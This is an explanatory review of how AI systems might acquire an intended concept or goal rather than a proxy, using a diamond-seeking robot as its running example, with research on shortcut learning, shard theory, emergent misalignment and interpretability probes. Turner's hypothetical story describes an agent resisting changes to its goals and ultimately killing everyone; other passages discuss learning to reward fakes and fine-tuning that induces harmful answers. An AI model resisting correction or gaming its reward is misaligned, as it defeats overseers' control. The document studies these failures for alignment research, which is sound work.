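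A model may also give a wrong answer even though it has learned the intended rule. When o3 saw the ConceptARC grids as pictures, it stated the intended rule for 40 per cent of tasks but produced the correct grid for only 29 per cent. Something similar may happen with Bongard problems, puzzles from 1970 in which the solver has to say what distinguishes two groups of pictures, such as the size of the shapes. Beger and colleagues summarise several recent studies as finding that models fail these puzzles mainly because they misperceive the pictures. One benchmark used in this work, *Bongard-RWR+* (2025), has realistic images. *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (2026) tests separately whether models can sort the pictures when given the rule and whether they can find the rule themselves. Separate tests would also be sensible for diamonds, since a model that knows what a diamond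 is may still misread a blurred photograph.

Testing each rule on many cases also helps. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new tasks with ten test grids each. The best openly available model tested got 63 per cent of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24 per cent of the tasks. The two figures would be about the same if a model either found the full rule or failed completely. Some of the model's rules presumably covered only some of the cases, though mistakes in applying a correct rule would have a similar effect, because one wrong cell makes a grid incorrect. The models' internal representations also grouped tasks more by the operation required, such as recolouring or moving an object, than by the concept the tasks were meant to test.

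How much a correct answer tells us depends on the alternatives. Suppose a proxy rule gives the same answer as the intended rule on a fraction $q$ of test cases, chosen independently, and the learner applies its rule without slips. Then $k$ correct answers in a row favour the intended rule over the proxy by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{q}\right)^{k}$$

Ten correct answers raise the odds that the network has learned "diamond" rather than a rival rule by a factor of about 1,000 if the two rules agree on half of test cases, but only about 3 if they agree on 90 per cent. The shop rule agrees with "diamond" on every clip of a diamond in a shop, so even a million correct answers on such clips would be no evidence that the network had learned "diamond" rather than the shop rule.

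### Counterexamples

The obvious remedy is to train on cases where the proxy gives the wrong answer. In *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2020) argue that more data from the same distribution can't fix a shortcut. They train networks on pairs of nearly identical examples with different labels, and use each pair to steer the network toward the detail that changes the label. For diamonds, a pair could be two photographs of the same ring on the same counter, one set with a diamond and the other with glass. The method improved results on test data that differed from the training data, but someone has to find or make the pairs.

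Variety in the training data generally matters more than quantity. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports that, in experiments on artificial data, making the training environments more diverse gave the largest improvement in picking out the right features. Increasing the number of samples from 200 to 2,000 also helped, but with diminishing returns once the environments were diverse. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) points out that collecting data from several sources doesn't guarantee this variety. In the case of diamonds, for example, videos from fifty jewellers in ten countries would still all show shops.

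A developer might instead let the network choose which examples need labels, starting with those it is least confident about. But a network that has learned a proxy can be confidently wrong about whole classes of cases. The network in the earlier example would be highly confident that the diamond in the field was not a diamond, so it would never select that case for labeling.

Rare counterexamples can also have too little effect. Suppose only one CoinRun level in 10,000 has a moved coin. An agent that ignores the coin then loses at most 0.01 per cent of the available reward on average, so training has almost no reason to correct it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes a different objective. The regret of an agent's policy $\pi$ in a level $\ell$ is the difference between the best achievable reward, $V^*(\ell)$, and the reward it gets. Training then aims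 to make the worst case as good as possible:

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\ell}\,\big[V^*(\ell) - V^{\pi}(\ell)\big]$$

An agent that runs past a moved coin has a regret of up to 10 in that level, however rare the level is. The paper proves that a policy close to the best on average can still pursue the wrong goal if situations where the two goals call for different behavior are rare enough. A policy close to the best by the regret measure can't go badly wrong in this way, but the proof doesn't guarantee that training will find such a policy. The method also needs training levels that include these situations, and a reward that is correct in them. For example, if the reward comes from a camera that can't distinguish moissanite from diamond, the regret for making moissanite is zero.

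### Training classifiers to disagree

Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, looks for proxies that nobody has thought of. It trains one network with several output layers, called heads, each of which gives its own answer. Every head has to fit the labelled examples. The heads also have to give statistically independent answers on a set of unlabelled examples from the setting where people will use the system. Writing $f_i$ for the answers of head $i$, training minimises

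$$\sum_i L_{\text{xent}}(f_i) \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{i\neq j} L_{\text{MI}}(f_i, f_j) \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_i L_{\text{reg}}(f_i)$$

The $L_{\text{xent}}$ term measures errors on the labelled examples. $L_{\text{MI}}$ is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled examples, which is how much one head's answer helps predict the other's. $L_{\text{reg}}$ stops a head from giving the same answer to everything, and the constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the relative weights of the terms. After training, a person labels a few of the examples on which the heads disagree most, and the developer keeps the head that is most accurate on them.

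Suppose the unlabelled pictures contain equal numbers of diamonds in shops, diamonds elsewhere, other things in shops and other things elsewhere. A head that detects diamonds and a head that detects shops will agree on half of the pictures, and knowing one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's, so $L_{\text{MI}}$ is zero. The person then needs to label only one picture of a diamond in a drawer to show which head is right. Rewarding disagreement instead would work less well, because one head could use the same feature as the other and give the opposite answer.

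Lee and colleagues tested this on photographs of birds, after removing every training picture that showed a water bird on land or a land bird on water. They measured each classifier's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. DivDis scored 82.4 per cent, compared with 34.8 per cent for two networks trained separately, which had both presumably learned to rely on the background. With four extra labels, DivDis did better than two other methods that used 128. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) describes a similar method that also works when the proxy fits every training example.

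DivDis did less well on photographs of celebrities' faces, where its accuracy on the worst group was only 55 per cent. A rival method reached 81 per cent when the researchers tuned its settings using group labels, but only 41 per cent without them.

The method also depends heavily on the unlabelled pictures. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) uses the term "spurious ratio" for the share of examples on which a proxy agrees with the correct answer. This ratio is one half in the example with four equal groups. If 90 per cent of the unlabelled pictures followed the old pattern, with diamonds in shops and other things elsewhere, the diamond head and the shop head would share about half a bit of information, out of a possible one bit. Training would then push the heads toward some other pair of rules that looked more independent. If all the pictures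 followed the pattern, the correct pair would get the worst possible score.

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to the agent that ran past the coin. The system explored 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving any reward, and produced two hypotheses about what the reward had been for. A person looked at a typical image for each and picked the one with the coin. After further training on that hypothesis, the agent got the coin in 71.7 per cent of new levels, compared with 59.1 per cent for an ordinary agent and 55.5 per cent for a program that only moved right. An agent that pursued both hypotheses, without a person choosing between them, got the coin in 65.4 per cent.

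One answer from a person therefore made a real difference, but the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. Without a comparison with an agent trained on moved coins from the start, it's hard to tell whether this agent misunderstood the goal in those levels or just failed to reach the coin. The algorithm is also proprietary, and some of the researchers worked for Aligned AI, which develops it, so independent replication would be especially useful.

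A person could easily recognise the coin, but with diamonds the disputed example might be a photograph of a polished moissanite. Someone who can't distinguish moissanite from diamond will choose the head that makes the same mistake. Having her label more pictures won't help, because she will repeat the mistake, but sending a few of the disputed stones to a laboratory would.

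## From having the concept to acting on it

A system can know what diamonds are without acting on that knowledge. Alex Turner's 2022 training story describes how ordinary rewards might turn the knowledge into a goal. He made up the details so that people could find specific faults in them, and did not offer the story as a forecast of how developers will build powerful AI.

Turner uses the word "shard" for a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. In his example, someone wants pretzels only when a bag of them is nearby. The goal in the story is an agent whose strongest shard is about diamonds, though it will have others.

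### Turner's story

Training begins with self-supervised learning on several kinds of data that include more about diamonds than usual. This should give the network a world model that includes the concept of diamond. The developers then add a memory and a component that outputs actions, and train the system to imitate people in simulated environments before moving it to a real robot. Some of these people walk toward diamonds because they want them. Imitating people teaches the robot to get around. It also makes representing diamonds useful for another task, because some of the people's movements depend on where the diamonds are.

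Next, the developers use reinforcement learning, rewarding the robot for going near a diamond. To stop it from learning "go to gems" or "go to shiny objects", they sometimes replace the diamond with a sapphire, five chairs, a white shiny object or some other small object, and penalise the robot for approaching. Turner imagined between 50 and 1,000 of these trials.

We can work out roughly what they would teach. Suppose the robot decides whether to approach by adding up weighted features of what it sees, and that at first it is equally likely to approach anything. It approaches each of the five things once, for a reward of 1 if it is the diamond and −1 otherwise. A policy-gradient method, which makes rewarded actions more likely and penalised ones less likely, then changes the weight $w_k$ of feature $k$ as follows:

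$$\Delta w_k \;\propto\; \alpha_k \sum_i r_i\, z_{k,i}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward in situation $i$, $z_{k,i}$ is 1 if feature $k$ is present there and 0 if not, and $\alpha_k$ is how strongly the network represents feature $k$. The table gives the sum for five features. The last column adds a situation in which a polished moissanite fools the person giving the rewards.

| Feature | Turner's five cases | With a rewarded moissanite |
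|---|---|---|
| Diamond | +1 | +1 |
| Gem | 0 | +1 |
| Shiny | −1 | 0 |
| Object of any kind | −3 | −2 |
| Looks like diamond to the person giving rewards | +1 | +2 |

In Turner's five cases, only "diamond" and "looks like diamond to the person giving rewards" gain weight. Turner expects "diamond" to win because the network already represents it strongly and has never seen anyone give out these rewards. He adds that a robot at this stage doesn't know it is in training, so it can't pretend to like diamonds to protect some other goal. The developers could also put a written label under the stone to activate the concept more strongly, or look inside the network and choose objects so that only the diamond concept separates the rewarded cases from the penalised ones.

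The mix of cases also matters. If the diamond appeared four times as often as each other object, "gem" would get +3 and "shiny" +2 in the first round, and only later penalties would lower them.

### Prototypical diamonds

Turner claims that this kind of training makes an exact definition of diamond unnecessary. The more strongly an object activates the robot's diamond concept, the more the robot favours approaching it, so the robot steers toward prototypical diamonds. This seems a good answer to the puzzle of whether lonsdaleite, the hexagonal kind, counts as diamond, because an agent that can make ordinary diamonds has little need to decide.

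The thing that most strongly activates an AI's diamond concept may not be a diamond. Turner imagines a flaw that makes the concept respond very strongly to diamond-shaped colonies of bacteria on the third Tuesday of the year. He thinks an agent that understands itself would avoid exploiting such a flaw, because it would predict that doing so would produce no diamonds. Similarly, someone who wants to spend time with friends doesn't look for a way to trick himself into feeling that he has.

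One commenter asked how an agent could tell this kind of self-deception from thinking hard about what to do, since an agent that considers enough plans will eventually come across some that fool it. Turner said he was confident that the two differ, but granted that he had not yet given a general rule for which plans the agent would refuse to consider. The friends example works because the person can check a plan against a sound idea of friendship, whereas an agent whose only idea of diamond includes the bacteria has no sounder idea to check its plans against.

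### When a fake earns the reward

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thought that most pieces of the story were right but that its assumption that people would give the rewards correctly was a fatal flaw. If people make systematic mistakes, the system can learn those mistakes.

Turner answered with the example of a trainer who rewards the robot 99 per cent of the time for cut stones and 90 per cent of the time for uncut ones. The robot would then somewhat prefer cut stones, which seems harmless. Wentworth replied that missing rewards are safe errors, and that the dangerous error is rewarding something the trainer doesn't want, such as a convincing fake. In the table, rewarding one moissanite gives "looks like diamond" twice the total of "diamond".

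Turner's main defence is that the robot won't have a concept of the rewarding process so early in training. Then $\alpha$, the strength of the "looks like diamond" feature relative to the "diamond" feature, would be small. A feature's effect on the decision is its weight times its strength, so it grows with $\alpha^2$. With the totals in the last column, "looks like diamond" has more effect than "diamond" if $2\alpha^2 > 1$, so Turner is right if $\alpha$ is below about 0.71. Wentworth pointed out that the system needn't understand the trainer. It only needs a short description of her errors, and "things that pass for diamonds" is a natural category, since people use all of them in jewellery. A network trained mostly on pictures probably represents that category very well.

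Turner also expected the later tasks to help, because many of them, such as video games in which the agent collects diamonds, would hardly involve the look-alike shard. This reply seems weak because a diamond in a video game contains no carbon. Rewarding the agent for collecting one therefore strengthens "things people call diamonds" at least as much as "diamond".

Turner and Wentworth also disagreed about how quickly errors add up. Suppose the robot receives 1,000 rewards, ten of them for fakes. The "looks like diamond" shard predicts all 1,000, and the "diamond" shard predicts only the 990 for real diamonds. If a shard's influence grows in proportion to the rewards it predicts, "looks like diamond" ends up about 1 per cent ahead. If each rewarded fake instead doubles its influence relative to the "diamond" shard, it ends up ahead by a factor of 1,024. Neither Turner nor Wentworth had measurements.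 Turner guessed that the relationship was smooth, and Wentworth expected something closer to the exponential case, though he later said that his argument didn't depend on the exact rate.

Quintin Pope, who works with Turner on shard theory, expected the agent to end up with many shards, each based on a slightly different concept of diamond. The agent might prefer cut stones to giant slabs of pure diamond but still value both. Turner liked this outcome because the more shards influence a decision, the more likely it is that one of them is the intended one. Wentworth replied that the proxies would probably fail together. This is plausible for diamonds, since a good fake satisfies "shiny", "gem" and "looks like diamond" all at once.

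Wentworth's other objection was that "approach a diamond" is a compound. The robot may have a concept of diamond from pretraining, but training still has to combine it with a concept of approaching, and perhaps with one of the robot's own position. Turner said his story already allowed for this. The choice of compound matters because an agent rewarded for being near diamonds may want to stay near them and never think of making any. Wentworth therefore suggested rewarding it for causing more diamond to exist. Turner agreed that the developers could add this, but thought a desire to acquire diamonds would probably extend to making them anyway. He compared it to his own liking for the idea of Dyson swarms (vast collections of solar panels around a star), which nobody rewarded him for building.

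### What happens when the agent gets smarter

In the rest of Turner's story, the robot solves mazes, plays simulated chess and takes on harder tasks, always with a diamond and a reward at the end. It also faces gambles, such as a choice between two certain diamonds with a penalty and an even chance of five diamonds with a reward, which should make it care about larger numbers of diamonds. Shards for gaining power, winning games, human approval and the reward itself also grow, but Turner expects the diamond shard to grow most because a diamond is present at every reward.

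Eventually the agent understands its own training and tries to control how it changes. It rejects plans that would make it care less about diamonds, because they would lead to fewer diamonds. The agent then kills everyone and makes a great many diamonds. Turner accepts this outcome because the story is only meant to test whether developers can give an AI the goal they chose.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted that the agent would still have its original goal by this stage. He argued that rewarding a robot for finding diamonds produces a robot that finds diamonds. Teaching it to think, he said, requires harder tasks, which reward goals such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Turner replied that his story already includes harder tasks and that he expects some of these other goals to form.

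Soares also expected the agent to learn many inexact versions of the diamond goal, such as caring about glitter, stylised cuts, or being near diamonds rather than about diamonds existing. Turner asked why the agent would have these goals instead of the intended one rather than alongside it. He agreed that the diamond shard might fail to form properly, and called this one of the main ways the story could go wrong, but he thought fairly simple measures could probably prevent it.

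The hardest part of the dispute is about what happens when an agent reflects on its own values. People often care intensely about someone in front of them and little about distant strangers. When they notice this, some conclude that they should care more about strangers, and others that they needn't care so much about anyone. Soares argued that we can't predict which of an agent's conflicting shards will survive this process, and that the strongest may not. Turner answered that an agent that decides mainly by counting diamonds won't choose new goals that lead to fewer diamonds.

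That answer works if the diamond shard controls the agent's decisions when the agent starts revising its goals. Another commenter thought that the shards most closely tied to planning, such as those for gaining power or doing research, would have the advantage. The diamond shard could also turn out to be more like an urge to eat ice cream when you see it than a belief that eating ice cream is valuable in itself. Turner expects otherwise because the shard would have taken part in planning throughout training. This is possible, but he hasn't shown that it would happen.

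*Shard theory alignment has important, often-overlooked free parameters* makes a related criticism about timing. If the agent starts protecting its goals too early, it will lock in goals that are too simple, but if it starts too late, it will already have learned to exploit flaws in the reward. Developers also have to choose the tasks and how fast they get harder. For example, a beginner who plays only against a very strong chess program, with a reward for each captured piece, will learn to trade pieces rather than to win.

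Turner replied that he had listed many of these open questions himself, and that the method might work for most reasonable choices even if nobody knows that yet. The post's author answered that developers need some way to find out. This seems fair, and experiments on small agents could at least begin to provide one.

### Setting the value directly

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, proposed skipping most of the reward training. He imagines a future AI that works roughly the way he thinks the brain does, with a world model that produces thoughts and a separate component that assigns each thought a value. Developers would find the concept they want in the world model and set its value very high.

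He explains the idea with a person whose greatest hero announces that the moon is wonderful. The person becomes a moon enthusiast, gazes at it, collects moon-themed cards and would fight a villain who planned to destroy it. In a simplified form, the value of a thought $T$ is

$$V(T) = \sum_c a_c(T)\, v_c$$

where $v_c$ is the value of concept $c$ and $a_c(T)$ is how much the concept contributes to the thought. Raising $v_{\text{moon}}$ makes every plan that involves the moon more attractive.

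Byrnes's target was "human flourishing", but the same steps would apply to diamond. The AI watches videos, and the developers record which of its neurons are active when someone says "diamond". They check that these neurons represent diamond, for example by studying when else they are active and what they connect to. Finally, they give the concept a high value and reduce the value of everything else, perhaps gradually so that the AI still recharges its batteries.

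Nobody has to reward the AI for each stone it approaches, so the developers can't mistakenly reward it for approaching a fake. But they can make a similar mistake by picking out the wrong concept. Byrnes acknowledges that the neurons they find might represent "person saying the words" or "person saying the words in a video". He also thinks it is particularly important for the AI to regard the real world as real and the videos as not real, which might require some training in a robot body.

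Wentworth's point about compounds also applies here. The moon enthusiast in the example wants to look at the moon, visit it, protect it and own pictures of it. Similarly, giving "diamond" a high value doesn't determine whether the AI will make diamonds, guard the existing ones or collect photographs of them. Byrnes expects useful habits would have to acquire some value of their own, so the AI could also come to value the means for their own sake. He presents the plan as the least bad he knows for this kind of AI and says he can't tell whether it would work.

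### Narrow training that reaches a broad concept

Turner's story depends on a small amount of reward training attaching to a concept the network already has. Researchers have found something like this in language models through fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples.

The best-known case came from Jan Betley and colleagues in 2025. As Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, describe it, the model learned to write code with hidden security flaws and then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect called emergent misalignment. When the examples presented the same insecure code as teaching material, this didn't happen. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues explain the difference by treating the model as a mixture of characters,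 or personas:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{p} P(y \mid x, p)\, P(p \mid x)$$

The probability that a model gives a particular answer to a prompt depends on how each persona would answer and how likely the model is to adopt that persona. Every example of insecure code fits a programmer who means harm, so fine-tuning on these examples raises the probability of that persona for all prompts, including those about marriage or history.

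This supports Turner's premise, because a narrow set of examples apparently drew on a broad concept that the model already had. It also supports Wentworth, because the model was trained to write a certain kind of code and picked up something else that all the examples had in common. Similarly, if everyone in the robot's imitation data wants diamonds to sell them, the robot might learn to seek valuables.

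A few examples in a prompt can have almost the same effect as fine-tuning, which is further evidence that the concept comes first. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) compares the two for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, using questions and answers in which an AI claims to be conscious. Averaged across the behaviours tested, the fine-tuned model showed the related behaviour 31.5 per cent of the time, and the ordinary model showed it 27.4 per cent of the time after seeing ten examples in its prompt. A prompt can't change a model's weights, so the ordinary model must already have been able to behave this way. A direct instruction to pretend to be conscious raised the figure to 82.3 per cent, so neither set of examples brought out everything the model could do.

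### How reliably it attaches

In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested copies of the same models saved at many points in pretraining. They gave each copy about 100 harmless facts about a famous person, such as the name of Hitler's dog, and asked questions that required identifying the person. From about two trillion words or word fragments of training onward, the larger model named Hitler about 90 per cent of the time. But on questions that required a further step, such as naming his doctor, its accuracy varied between 20 and 95 per cent from one saved copy to the next.

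Fine-tuning was just as erratic. The same training on insecure code made some copies more misaligned and others slightly safer. Wen and colleagues suspect that the representations needed for this kind of generalisation can break and recover during pretraining, even while the models' scores on ordinary tests stay stable. If the same is true of robots, two networks that recognise diamonds equally well might learn different goals from identical rewards.

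One of their tests comes close to Wentworth's worry about fakes. The prompt contained only claims that were obviously true or obviously false, so "is true" and "sounds true" fitted the examples equally well. The researchers then asked about surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury is longer than its year. Some copies followed the truth and others followed what sounded true, and further pretraining didn't steadily improve this.

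Model size may also matter. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compares 12 models and reports that those with more than 200 billion parameters consistently became misaligned after this kind of fine-tuning, while those below 70 billion did not. But Gilligan-Lee and colleagues found misalignment in models with 32 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, so the threshold can't be general. The results may conflict because the researchers used different training data or measured misalignment differently.

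### Habits that stay where the model learned them

Turner needs the diamond shard to be active in nearly all situations, including ones unlike those in training. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied when a learned habit spreads beyond the situations it was trained in. They fine-tuned 120 models, using two base models, four habits and 15 sets of standing instructions such as "You are a helpful assistant". They chose mentioning goblins as one of the habits because OpenAI had reported that a chatbot rewarded for creature metaphors in one persona began to mention goblins outside that persona.

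Zhao and colleagues measured how much more often each model showed the habit under its training instructions than under others. The habit was more confined to its training instructions when they moved the model's internal state further from its default, with correlations of 0.72 for one base model and 0.59 for the other. To check that the relationship was causal, they first trained a model to respond under "playful" instructions as it would by default. When the model then learned to flatter users under those instructions, the habit spread much more widely, and the gap between the training instructions and the others fell from 26 percentage points to 5.6. For the goblin habit, the gap fell only from 61.9 points to 51.3.

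So a robot that learns to seek diamonds in a laboratory might seek them only there. Training it in varied places might help, for the same reason that this helps against the shop rule. It is less clear what a robot's default state would be.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a simple pattern in how far such behaviour spreads. If $r_{\text{in}}$ is the rate of the behaviour on the training topic and $r_{\text{out}}$ the rate elsewhere, then approximately

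$$\Phi^{-1}(r_{\text{out}}) = a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(r_{\text{in}})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve. With $a=-1$ and $b=1$, for instance, a rate of 50 per cent on the topic goes with 16 per cent elsewhere, and 84 per cent with 50. Models of different sizes and from different developers fell on roughly the same line. Training for less time or with smaller steps moved a model along the line, so it spread the behaviour less mainly because it had learned it less well. Fine-tuning only the later layers made the line flatter for unsafe behaviour. A developer who wants a goal to spread would presumably look for the opposite, a steeper line.

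### Blocking the unwanted concept

If the developers know which wrong concept the system might learn, they can try to block it during training. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this by finding the direction $d$ in the network's activations that represents the unwanted concept. With $d$ scaled to length one, the method removes that component from the activations $h$ throughout fine-tuning:

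$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d$$

Training then has to build on something other than the blocked concept. In Turner's story, the developers could block "shiny" while the robot learns which objects to approach.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues see two drawbacks. Someone has to know in advance which concept to block, and blocking it also removes information that the network may need. Shininess, for example, is useful evidence that a stone is a polished diamond. Their alternative fine-tunes the model once in the ordinary way and finds the strongest direction of change in each adjusted weight matrix, given by two vectors $u$ and $v$. They then discard that model, start again and subtract this direction from every update $g$:

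$$g' = g - \langle g,\, uv^{\top}\rangle\, uv^{\top}$$

The network keeps what it had already learned along this direction, but fine-tuning can't make it rely on the direction more. In a model fine-tuned on insecure code, the method removed all the misalignment the researchers measured and kept 98 per cent of the task performance that ordinary fine-tuning gave. In a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, it cut misalignment to about a fifth. Fine-tuning a model on financial advice from a right-leaning set of Reddit posts had shifted its answers on unrelated political topics to the right. The method more than halved that shift and improved the financial advice.

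The method assumes that the unwanted factor is more consistent across the examples than the task is. This is reasonable for a malicious persona that appears across many kinds of code. In Turner's training, however, the diamond may be the most consistent feature of the rewarded cases, so the method would block the concept the developers want. They would have to inspect the direction before removing it, as the researchers recommend.

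Choosing the right concept matters. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) describes a test on a medical language model that predicts deaths. Blocking features related to artifacts in the records improved its predictions, while blocking the same number of features related to mortality made them worse, so the improvement didn't come just from having fewer features.

Image classifiers are closer to the robot's situation. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) steers them toward the parts of a picture that show relevant concepts. This worked better than steering them toward the whole object, on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of pictures. Removing the part of the training objective that deals with everything outside those concepts made little difference on some familiar pictures but significantly lowered accuracy on unfamiliar ones. For diamonds, this suggests that developers should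 discourage reliance on the shop as well as encourage attention to the stone. But this kind of guidance can't teach a classifier to tell a diamond from a fake that looks the same.

### From language models to a robot

These experiments make it more plausible that brief training can draw on concepts from pretraining. The CoinRun agent had no pretraining, so it is only weak evidence against Turner's story.

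None of the fine-tuning experiments trained an agent to seek a physical object, though. A language model expresses a persona through what it writes, and its training text contains many examples of malicious people writing. A robot has to connect the diamond concept to movements, and its pretraining may contain very little about pursuing diamonds over days or weeks. The robot's choices also affect its later training, whereas the fine-tuned language models mostly learned from fixed sets of examples. If the robot starts out preferring cut stones, it will approach more of them and collect more rewards for them.

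A direct test would take robots that have already learned about diamonds from video and text, and reward them for approaching diamonds in a few hundred trials. For half of the robots, some of the rewarded stones would be fakes. Each robot would then watch someone drop a rough diamond and a polished moissanite into a liquid in which only the diamond sinks, and choose between the two stones. If the robots trained without fakes went to the rough stone and the others went to the moissanite, Wentworth would be right about the effect of bad rewards. If nearly all of them went to the rough stone, Turner's claim that a few mistakes do little harm would look much stronger.

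## Locating the concept inside a trained model

Besides using labelled diamonds to reward a system for how it treats them, developers can record the network's internal activity when it is shown the stones and look for a pattern that appears only for diamonds. If they find one, they can read it to check what the system classifies as a diamond, or try to build a goal on it, as Byrnes proposed.

### From examples to a direction

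The activations of one layer form a list of numbers, the vector $h$. Most methods assume that the network represents a concept as a direction in the space of these vectors, as Schut and colleagues did with AlphaZero. The simplest way to find the direction is to average the activations for diamonds and subtract the average for other things:

$$w = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h\in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h\in H^-} h$$

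$H^+$ contains the activations recorded on diamonds and $H^-$ those recorded on everything else. The score for a new picture is the dot product $h\cdot w$, and a high score means "diamond".

A linear probe gets its direction by training. It turns the score into a probability $p$ and chooses the $w$ that makes the labels most probable:

$$\min_w\; -\sum_i \big[\,y_i\log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big], \qquad p_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-h_i\cdot w}}$$

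Here $y_i$ is 1 if example $i$ is a diamond and 0 if it isn't.

Developers can test a direction on new stones, which shows whether it detects diamonds. They can also intervene, by adding some multiple of it to the activations while the network is running:

$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

If adding the direction to the network's activations makes it describe a diamond when it is shown a glass bead, the direction affects what the network does. A good detection score can't show this, because a network may contain information it never uses.

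A direction can detect a concept well but work badly when added to the activations. Suppose one unit in the network responds to diamond plus glare, $z+g$, and another responds only to glare, $g$. Glare is equally common in pictures with and without diamonds, so it averages out, and the difference of means is $(1, 0)$. A probe can detect diamonds better by subtracting the second unit from the first. This cancels the glare and leaves $z$, so the probe's direction, $(1, -1)$, is a perfect detector. But adding $(1, -1)$ to the activations also turns down the glare unit, so the network behaves as if the lighting had changed too.

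### Features found without labels

A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without being told which concepts to look for. It is a second, small network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list $z$, most of whose entries are zero, and then reconstructs the original from it:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets small values to zero. Training makes $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible while keeping $z$ sparse. Each entry of $z$ is a feature, and its column in $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction that developers can add to the activations. Another AI system reads the texts that activate a feature and writes a label for it, such as "mentions of living rooms".

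This comes close to the hope, described on Arbital, that diamond might be category number 803,844 in a good world model and that a program could find it. Some of these dictionaries have a million features or more, and some features have very convincing labels. For a few years, many researchers expected these dictionaries to be the best way to find concepts in a network.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared them with simpler methods on two of Google's small Gemma 2 language models. It used 500 concepts, with 144 training examples for each, written mostly by another AI system. The detection test included texts that used a related word in a different sense; for the gem, an example would be a text about a baseball diamond. To test steering, the researchers added each method's direction to the activations while the model followed unrelated instructions. An AI judge gave the output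 three scores from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three.

| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| One direction trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
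| Autoencoder feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its written label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The detection score is the probability that a method scores a random text with the concept higher than a random text without it. The linear probe detects the concept as well as any other method but steers the model worse than almost all of them, possibly for the same kind of reason as in the glare example. Using labelled examples to choose the autoencoder feature made detection far better and steering very slightly worse.

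A program that only counts words, without using anything inside the model, scored 0.914 at detecting whether a text is about diamonds. The task is evidently easy, so a direction's success at it is little evidence that the direction captures the concept.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoders performed poorly partly because of bad labels, which often describe single words and miss more abstract ideas. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) followed this up by selecting and labelling the features with supervision. Steering then came close to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that had averaged 0.615 in the original comparison. But supervision removes part of the features' appeal, because someone again has to supply labelled examples of the concept.

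In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoder features help when labels are scarce, unbalanced or partly wrong. For each of 113 classification tasks, they used validation data to pick the best of five ordinary kinds of probe. They then repeated the selection with probes built on autoencoder features added to the options. With plenty of data, they picked the new probes for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result got slightly worse. The features didn't help on average in any of the harder conditions either.

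Their most relevant test used eight tasks in which the new examples differed systematically from the training ones, such as being in another language or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Ordinary probes generally performed better than feature-based ones. In the task of detecting the phrase "living room", the eight most useful features included one for living rooms and one for materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature slightly improved the results on this task and one other. A readable label can therefore help someone notice that a probe depends on the wrong thing, although the researchers could get similar insights from simpler probes.

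The features that a sparse autoencoder finds may not be the network's own units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the directions that other autoencoders had found. Features from a large autoencoder often broke down into combinations of features from a smaller one. By stitching together autoencoders of different sizes, they also showed that the lists of features were incomplete. They suggest choosing a size to suit the task. A developer looking for diamond might then find one feature in a small autoencoder, and separate features for engagement rings, mines and drill bits in a larger one. She would have to decide which of these make up the concept she wants, because examining the network wouldn't give her the answer.

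### When the new cases are different

Probes learn shortcuts, just as whole networks do. If a probe for diamonds is trained on examples of diamonds in shops, the direction it finds can represent shops instead. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a well-known case. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to predict from a language model's activations whether a statement was true. Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that such probes failed on cases as basic as negated statements, which suggests that the probes had learned something that only correlated with truth in the training data.

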